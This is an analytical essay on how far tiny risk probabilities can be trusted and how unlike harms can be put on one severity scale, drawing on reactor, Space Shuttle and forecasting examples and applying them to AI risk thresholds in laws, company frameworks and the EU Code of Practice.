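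A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that there is any danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected one flawed argument, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound. The overall risk estimate depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, for which there is almost no evidence. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculate that this probability would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, given a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. They consider it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that most errors, such as a slip in the arithmetic, don't make a disaster any more likely.

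Uncertainty about an argument can raise an estimate of one in a billion a great deal but can barely lower it. Some people object that such uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it, but that is true only for moderate estimates. Others worry that the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument that this is safe is perfect either. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

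The argument is a convincing reason not to take a tiny probability at face value, but it can't supply a reliable replacement. For a regulator, it is mainly useful for showing what kind of extra evidence would help. Suppose a second team produces a separate argument with the same reported probability and the same chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the overall probability drops from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. If 1% of flaws affect both arguments, perhaps because the teams rely on the same physics, it drops only to about 12 in a billion. Even then, the second team's calculation is far more useful than another decimal place in the first.

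### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which American regulators published in 1975, was the first large application of fault trees and event trees to nuclear power. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The regulators withdrew their endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

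The estimate can now be compared with about half a century of operation. The table uses rounded totals and counts the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

| What is counted | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors in the US | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
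| Damaged reactors worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The American record is quite consistent with the study, but also with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The world record looks worse, although the study covered only American designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The last row shows how much shared causes matter. One tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors at Fukushima, so counting them as three independent failures instead of one accident makes the estimate look much worse.

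The study's list of scenarios proved more reliable than its estimate of the overall probability. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind. A fault tree can therefore show an analyst which part of a plant to fix even if its final probability is unreliable. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but a weaker reason to base a legal limit on the result.

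NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle differed by a factor of about 1,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reported that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

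The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* could hardly distinguish between the engineers' and the managers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'. A record too short to confirm a tiny probability can still refute one decisively, though usually only after fatal accidents.

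### Percentages or "1 in X"

When assessors have no model for calculating a probability, they ask people for their judgement, and the answers depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of about 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was well below one in a million.

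People who think in whole percentages have few options between zero and 1%, which may push their answers up. The examples of rare events may have the opposite effect. The experiment can't show which answer is closer to the truth, but it shows that many people have no stable probability for an assessor to find. If a law prohibited extinction risks above 1 in 10,000, whether AI met the limit would depend entirely on which answer form was used.

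Professional forecasters and experts disagree too, although by less. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) exchanged arguments for several months. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The institute later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the short-term questions, so short-term accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates.

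The two groups' medians for AI differ eightfold, but both are far above 1 in 10,000, so a regulator with that limit would reach the same conclusion from either. The form of the question is a greater concern, and the regulator could ask each person in both forms. If the answers differ, the regulator can point out the conflict, ask which answer the person stands by, and record the whole range if they can't decide.

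### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to estimate an AI risk in numbers concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a state. For each, it multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It calculates the chance of success by splitting the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and multiplying together the probability of each step given the one before.

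In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimated damage is:

$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

The researchers then estimated how AI would change each quantity, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts how successful the criminals would be with an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. An earlier paper by the same team, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains that initial estimates must rely heavily on experts because so many AI risks lack precedents.

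The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a range for every quantity, discussed the results with the others, and then gave a final answer. This took so long that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, with these results for the yearly damage.

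| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest problems used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200 and the second a factor of about 100. It is odd that the second range is narrower, since it is for an AI system that didn't exist at the time. The human experts' answers moved the other way, with the chance of extreme damage growing as AI improved. Their estimates of the increase in damage were also sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

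Murray and colleagues checked some of their inputs. A specialist reviewed each model of attacks without AI, and another reviewed the simulated answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The researchers also calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much as those in their scenario, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024.

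None of these checks tested the predicted effect of AI against actual attacks. In two scenarios, the modelled damage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average. The models also leave out improvements in defence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions until somebody has validated them.

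A successor, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), uses the same basic multiplication to convert AI companies' differently worded cyber thresholds into a common measure, the expected harm that AI adds each year. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if an AI model were known to increase that cost by exactly 1%, the added harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The other values, including the chances of success, are the authors' illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

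The ransomware estimates are wide even though the attacks are common (128 successes a year in the scenario without AI), because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Better data could fix much of this, but there are no past cases to count for a biological attack that has never happened.

### What a wide interval can decide

Defenders of rough numbers argue that people have to make decisions about risk with whatever estimates exist, because doing nothing while waiting for good ones is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the debate about AI with the decision to launch *Challenger*, observes that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgement.

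A wide interval is most useful when the limit falls outside it. With the ransomware estimate of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, an activity would clearly fail a limit of $5 million a year and pass one of $5 billion. For limits between those values, the result depends on which figure the regulator uses. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its median is about $124 million and its mean about $450 million. With a limit of $200 million, the activity would pass on the median and fail on the mean, and there would be a 38% chance that the true figure is above the limit. Regulators should therefore specify whether a threshold for an uncertain risk applies to the median, the mean or an upper percentile. A limit on expected harm has to use the mean, which is also the figure most sensitive to guesses about the worst cases.

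Estimates with wide intervals are more useful for comparing options than for applying a threshold, which requires the absolute level of risk. If a safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds, it halves the damage whether the original figure was $10 million or $1 billion, because uncertainty about the number of attackers affects the estimates with and without the safeguard equally. Murray and colleagues recommend their results for this kind of relative comparison.

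Some AI developers have put numbers on capabilities instead of harm. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic defined its cyber threshold as a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, which researchers could measure in an experiment.

### Checking many estimates together

Estimates of 1 in 10,000 a year can be tested in a reasonable time only as a large group. Researchers could gather 10,000 such estimates from power plants, chemical works and railways, and count the failures over ten years. If the estimates were right, there would be about ten failures. A hundred would mean that engineers' estimates were ten times too low on average. For a single hazard, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts the smaller and more common accidents of the same type.

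Researchers could measure model error by asking several teams to assess the same plant independently. If each team reported an uncertainty of a factor of ten but their answers differed by a factor of 1,000, the reported ranges would be far too narrow.

Modellers could start testing their estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime now. They would publish predictions of next year's ransom payments and successful attacks, alongside predictions from experts who guessed the totals without splitting the attack into steps. If the guesses proved more accurate, the steps would have added detail without improving the estimate. The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which examined attacks on large financial companies, found no public source with complete data on how many involved AI. Insurers and police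 forces would have to share confidential records to produce a reliable count.

A pooled test could probably show whether estimates are reliable down to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Below that, even a large collection would produce too few failures to check them. If engineers' estimates proved accurate to within a factor of ten in the testable range, a regulator could reasonably apply numerical limits there with a tenfold margin. For a limit of 1 in a billion, the regulator would also need independent calculations and fixed design rules, because no record could show that the estimate was right.

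## Whether unlike harms fit on one severity scale

A risk threshold needs a measure of severity as well as a reliable probability. Severity is fairly easy to state when the only harm is death or lost money. But a cyberattack can kill hospital patients, bankrupt companies and expose millions of medical records, and a censorship system can damage a country's institutions without killing anybody. Some designers put all these harms on one scale. If its top level includes a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and a total surveillance state, the scale implies that the three are about equally bad, and critics say nobody has shown this. Defenders reply that governments with limited budgets have to compare unlike harms anyway, and that a written scale at least makes the comparison public.

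### 272 experts and ten kinds of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a scale of this kind to compare 24 risks from AI, including weapons, fraud, discrimination and environmental harm. In their anonymous Delphi study, experts could revise their answers over three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

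Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was in the next five years. An expert who gave the top level 20 points was predicting a 20% chance of catastrophe. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, four of which are shown here.

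| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people |
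| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

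Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, but they also write that many risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable, citing two American guides to dam safety. Dam engineers mainly measure harm by lives lost, whereas an expert in the Delphi study could rate an outcome "catastrophic" because of any of ten kinds of harm. The comparison with dams therefore holds only if a catastrophe of each kind is about as bad as a million deaths.

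The researchers themselves doubt this. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. Some of the lower levels also seem to group harms of unequal severity. A data breach affecting slightly more than a million people and a disaster that kills half a million are both rated "severe". So is the extinction of any species, whether it is an obscure beetle or a fish that millions of people eat.

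The rule for combining harms makes these differences more important. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to rate the risk at the highest level any of those harms reached. The easiest definition to meet therefore has the most influence. If each of the ten kinds of harm had a 2% chance of reaching the top level, catastrophic, the risk as a whole would have an 18% chance of being catastrophic if the chances were independent, but only 2% if all ten always reached that level together. The published percentages don't show which kinds of harm the experts had in mind.

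### Where a $50 billion loss belongs

For both financial loss and property damage, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so losses in between have no level. The original scale had no gap, because "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Six experts tried out the survey before the main study and objected that this was too low, since some risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" to $100 billion but did not add a level for the losses in between, because they thought it would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

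The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion could contain a lot of probability. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of losing more than a given amount is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount, and puts the chance of losing more than $100 billion at 10%. The chance of losing more than $10 billion is then about 32%, so there is a 22% chance of a loss that has no level. Her answer for "catastrophic" could be anywhere from 10% to 32%, depending on how many of the losses in the gap she counts.

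A related problem is that the survey asked about harm "over the next 5 years", which could mean either the total or the worst single event. One expert thought that even with safeguards, it would be hard to keep the damage from discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year. That amount is in the gap, but five years of it would reach $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins.

### Dollars per death

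Any severity level defined by both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. In the Delphi study, "severe" begins just above 99 deaths or at $100 million, which implies about $1 million per death. "Catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. That figure would have been $10,000 under the researchers' original limit.

The amount of money equated with one death falls because the lower limit for deaths rises 10,000-fold between the two levels, while the lower limit for money rises only 1,000-fold. In the British risk register, the amount calculated from the upper limits rises from £1.25 million per death at the first level to £10 million at the fourth.

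California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola and colleagues explain. These limits imply a value of $20 million per person. New York's first version set the limits at 100 people and $1 billion, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, so it implied $10 million per person. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. The implied value per person doubled, probably without anyone in New York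 deciding that a life was worth more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, the implied rate is $100 million per person, though other readings of "thousands" and "hundreds" give anything from $20 million to $500 million. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred only to "many individuals", so it implied no rate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the new laws, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion and acknowledges that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness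 Framework*, so the definition of severe harm may soon change.

Governments compare deaths with money using an official figure, the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years.

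| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person | Compared with $13 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "severe" | 100 killed | $100 million | $1 million | 13 times lower |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 | 130 times lower |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million | Slightly lower |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.5 times higher |
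| OpenAI, for legal compliance | 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.5 times higher |
| OpenAI, own policy | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million | 8 times higher |

The two laws imply a value per death close to the official one if all the victims die. But they count a serious injury the same as a death. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 injuries are equivalent to five deaths, and the implied value rises to $200 million per death.

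The Delphi scale is much further from the official value, and it can put disasters in the wrong order. At the official $13 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. The scale rates that loss "catastrophic" and 900,000 deaths only "severe", although the deaths are 117 times worse. Even a $10 trillion loss would be equivalent to only 770,000 deaths.

Official values reflect what people in one country will pay to avoid small risks, and people in poorer countries can pay much less. The values may not apply to disasters that kill a large part of the population. Financial losses can also cause deaths, for example when a government has less to spend on hospitals. But even at $1 million per death, "catastrophic" should begin at a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the study's limit.

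A lawmaker could also object that "50 deaths or $1 billion" was never meant as an exchange rate. Both harms may be serious enough to justify the same duties, and round numbers are easy to write into a law. This is a good defence of a legal definition used only to decide which risks a company must assess. It works less well for a scale that researchers use to rank risks, because the ranking treats all harms at the same level as equal.

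The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also restricts what counts towards each total. The harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as lost property. If criminals used AI to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

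### A million deaths and the end of humanity

The top level of the Delphi scale has no upper limit. It includes both a million deaths and an "existential threat to humanity", although human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. If deaths were the only harm, a 10% chance of catastrophe could mean anywhere from 100,000 to 800 million expected deaths.

Studies define "catastrophic" differently, so the word is a poor guide when comparing them. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments required about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference from the Delphi results must come from the definition, but working out how much would require asking the same people about both death tolls.

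The "severe harm" category in OpenAI's framework has no upper limit either. It starts at thousands of deaths, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's example of a new biological weapon that could kill millions.

Averaging the levels loses even more detail. The Delphi study also reports each risk's mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 1,000 people, so it scores 4. Another has a 40% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so it scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. A manager who ranked risks by this mean would prioritize the first. The study's results include a milder case. Competition between AI developers and dangerous capabilities both have a mean of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and the second a 21.5% chance.

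Only four tenfold bands would be needed to cover death tolls from one million to the whole population. Extinction should probably have its own level above these, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. People disagree about how much worse that makes it, but a regulator could use the separate level to set a limit on extinction without first settling that question.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses recovery to draw a similar distinction. It reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that threaten huge populations but allow eventual recovery, as the world recovered from the 1918 flu, which killed 50–100 million people. After extinction, nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

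Irreversibility also makes smaller harms worse, most simply because they last longer. A government that unjustly imprisons 100,000 people for five years takes 500,000 years of freedom. If nobody can remove it for 50 years and it keeps that many people in prison throughout, it takes ten times as much. A scale can include this by measuring severity in person-years. People also lose the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage a year for ten years. Its expected damage is $1 billion if nobody can withdraw it, but only $100 million if regulators notice the damage and stop it after a year.

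The Delphi scale accounts for permanence in some harms but not others. Environmental damage ranges from "reversible" to "irreversible", and authoritarian takeover becomes authoritarian lock-in at the top level, but the financial levels don't distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones. OpenAI considers permanence separately from severity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and "immediate or irreversible". A capability is therefore not tracked if its harm would develop slowly and could be undone, even if that harm is severe.

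Whether a harm is permanent can also affect when to act. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes that developers raise an alarm before anyone has confirmed harm if severe, irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation can see the whole danger.

### Separate limits, the worst harm, or weights

Designers can avoid converting one kind of harm into another by giving each its own scale and limit, and requiring an activity to stay within every limit. EU law takes a similar approach to reporting accidents with high-risk AI. It lists infringements of fundamental rights separately from deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.

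Separate scales are much less useful than a single scale for ranking risks, because one risk is clearly worse than another only if it is worse on every scale. If two risks differ at random on three independent scales, one is worse on all three 25% of the time. With ten scales, this falls to 0.2%. Real harms tend to occur together, which makes clear rankings more common, but a government choosing between two safety programmes would still often have no clear ranking to use. Separate scales also take more work. A Delphi study that covers 24 risks, with and without new safeguards, would need 480 sets of ratings with ten scales instead of 48 with one.

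Rating each risk by its worst harm, as the Delphi study did, gives every risk one level without adding different harms together. But it ignores all the others. An attack that kills 900,000 people, causes $9 billion of damage and leads to an authoritarian takeover gets the same level as one that causes only the deaths. A safeguard that prevented the takeover and the damage would not change the rating.

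With explicit weights, an assessor converts every harm into a common unit and adds up the results. In units equivalent to one death, the total is:

$$H = D + \frac{M}{v} + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

D is the number of deaths, M the money lost and v the number of dollars equivalent to one death. Each x is the amount of some other harm, such as the number of people who had their data stolen, and w is its weight. The table applies the formula to an imaginary cyberattack that kills 300 people and costs $40 billion, ignoring other harms.

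| Dollars equivalent to one death | Source of the rate | Total, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 400,300 |
| $13 million | US Department of Transportation | about 3,400 |
| $20 million | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 2,300 |
| $100 million | OpenAI's own policy | 700 |

With a limit of 1,000 deaths or the equivalent, the attack would be below it only at OpenAI's rate. The table shows how much the result depends on the weight. The main advantage of explicit weights is that anyone can change one and see whether the decision changes.

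Weights have drawbacks too. An assessor can easily count a harm twice, for example by including a power cut under both infrastructure damage and financial loss. Somebody also has to choose a weight for a rigged election or a wrongful accusation, and defenders of worded scales object to giving rights a numerical value in this way.

Some harms don't yet have a measure that anyone could weight. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation, including election interference. The Delphi study had no column for harm to AI systems, which might be able to suffer, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column. The experts found this so difficult that the researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned against treating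 the low ratings as evidence that the issue is unimportant.

Risk thresholds probably work best with one shared scale for some harms and separate limits for others. Deaths, injuries and money can share a scale with published weights, because governments already compare them when they decide which roads to make safer. Rights and democratic institutions should have separate limits. A regulator deciding whether an activity may continue doesn't need to know whether a rigged election is worse than 50 deaths, as long as it has a limit for each, but someone dividing a budget does need to compare them and should show how the result changes under several sets of weights.

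### Testing the definitions

Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale. Researchers could ask people to choose between equally likely disasters, such as 10,000 deaths and an authoritarian takeover of a country of 10 million people, and change the number of deaths until the choice becomes difficult. They could then check whether each person's answers are consistent. For example, someone who thinks 1,000 deaths are as bad as losing $10 billion, and that losing $10 billion is as bad as exposing 100 million people's medical records, should also think 1,000 deaths are as bad as exposing those records. A scale with tenfold bands could work if most people's answers were consistent to within a factor of ten, but a single scale would give a false impression of agreement if they were typically inconsistent by a factor of 1,000.

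People who each rate harms consistently can still disagree, and better evidence may not change their minds, because comparing unlike harms is partly a question of values. AI experts have no special authority on how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of a democracy. The study should therefore include members of the public and publish the spread of answers as well as the average.

For a cheaper test of how much the existing results depend on the scale, researchers could repeat the Delphi survey with three randomly assigned versions. One would use the original scale, another would start "catastrophic" at $1 trillion, and the third would rate deaths alone. Some risks would need more experts, since only 34 people rated environmental harm. If the number of risks above 10% stayed close to 18 in all three groups, the uneven definitions would matter little for that result. If the number fell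 sharply when the financial limit rose, many of the predicted catastrophes would be financial losses equivalent to far fewer than a million deaths.

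## Which form holds a decision-maker to the limit

The people who apply a limit often want to go ahead with what it restricts, and the limit's form affects how they can get around it. Suppose an AI company has promised to release a model only if it is "unlikely" to help somebody kill 50 people within a year. Its risk team puts the chance at 1 in 500, and the directors decide that 1 in 500 is unlikely. If the promise had been "no more than 1 in 1,000", the directors couldn't have decided that 1 in 500 met it, but they could have asked the team to reconsider its assumption that 20 criminal groups would try. With ten groups, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 1,000 and the company could release the model.

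A number is harder to reinterpret than a word, but it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. If the limit is a word, the directors can interpret it loosely instead, and outsiders will struggle to prove that a rating of "unlikely" was wrong. The choice matters a great deal for advanced AI because companies write most of their own limits, make most of the estimates and earn money from each release.

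### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Most AI developers use capability thresholds, which are abilities defined in advance. If a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards before going further. One such threshold is the ability to guide a science graduate through making a known weapon.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they limit the harm itself. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, because tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of the harm it will do. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society is prepared. In 2024, companies seemed mostly to consider whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

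Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to work backward from a risk threshold when they set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The model may then raise each group's chance by half:

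$$20 \times (0.000015 - 0.00001) = 0.0001$$

The capability threshold is the test score at which experts expect a rise of that size. The permitted rise depends on how many groups attempt an attack, and is only 5% if 200 do, so the risk estimate is still uncertain. But analysts have to argue about the number of groups when they set the threshold, perhaps a year before a release, rather than in the week when the directors want to launch.

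Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds largely because they hold companies to a decision. A company that estimates a risk first and then decides how much is acceptable has a strong incentive to accept whatever it finds. A limit set in advance prevents this and links the estimate to an action. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for cyberattacks and weapons, so a company doesn't unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. They also leave companies free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

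However, AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and companies can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology. Somebody also has to decide how much a life or a future generation is worth. Precedents offer little guidance on where to set the limit for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. A company that sets its own limit could choose any number in that 100,000-fold range and cite a regulator in support.

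Another objection to a numerical limit is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Suppose a model's true risk is three times the limit, and about two-thirds of competent estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. With a single estimate, the model would wrongly pass about 16% of the time. If the company commissions five independent estimates and uses the lowest, the model would pass 58% of the time. If the company must use the median, it would pass 3% of the time. A numerical limit therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for which estimate counts.

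Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or giving each step of an attack to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only the chance that terrorists acquire a virus can't easily steer the final answer. But this doesn't help if all the assessors are optimistic. If each of five assessors gives a figure 30% too low, the product is about a sixth of what it should be.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Because less depends on the estimate, the company has less incentive to skew it, but it can also exceed the limit and carry on.

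### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected to shift companies towards safer practices. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk from its model. It may do so with numbers, ranges or words. The chapter gives three examples:

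- a score such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a matrix entry such as "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", which the drafters label quantitative although it consists of ranges

The company must also define measurable tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional, so a company could rate an attack as "unlikely" with "high" impact and never set a limit on likelihood. It would still have to take the estimate into account and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published template wording for companies. The template lists the probability of harm among the things a company considers, but its example of an unacceptable tier for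 cyberattacks describes what the model can do.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they must choose in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

Companies must also apply a safety margin. The Code doesn't fix its size, but the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of a set of hacking problems. If the company expects a gain of ten points before the next test and thinks its tests understate ability by five, it should act at 65%. The margin is much harder to check when a tier is defined in words, because nobody can subtract an allowance for weak tests from a phrase like "substantial help to attackers."

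The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. This matters for ranges because a limit on the upper end gives a company an incentive to report a narrow range. If the true value has often fallen outside a company's past ranges, the margin should be larger.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Before placing a model on the market, it must tell the EU's AI Office why it is going ahead and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. Stating these conditions could make even a worded rating testable. For example, a company might write that "low" would no longer apply if outside testers got past its safeguards in under ten hours.

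### What companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scores the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

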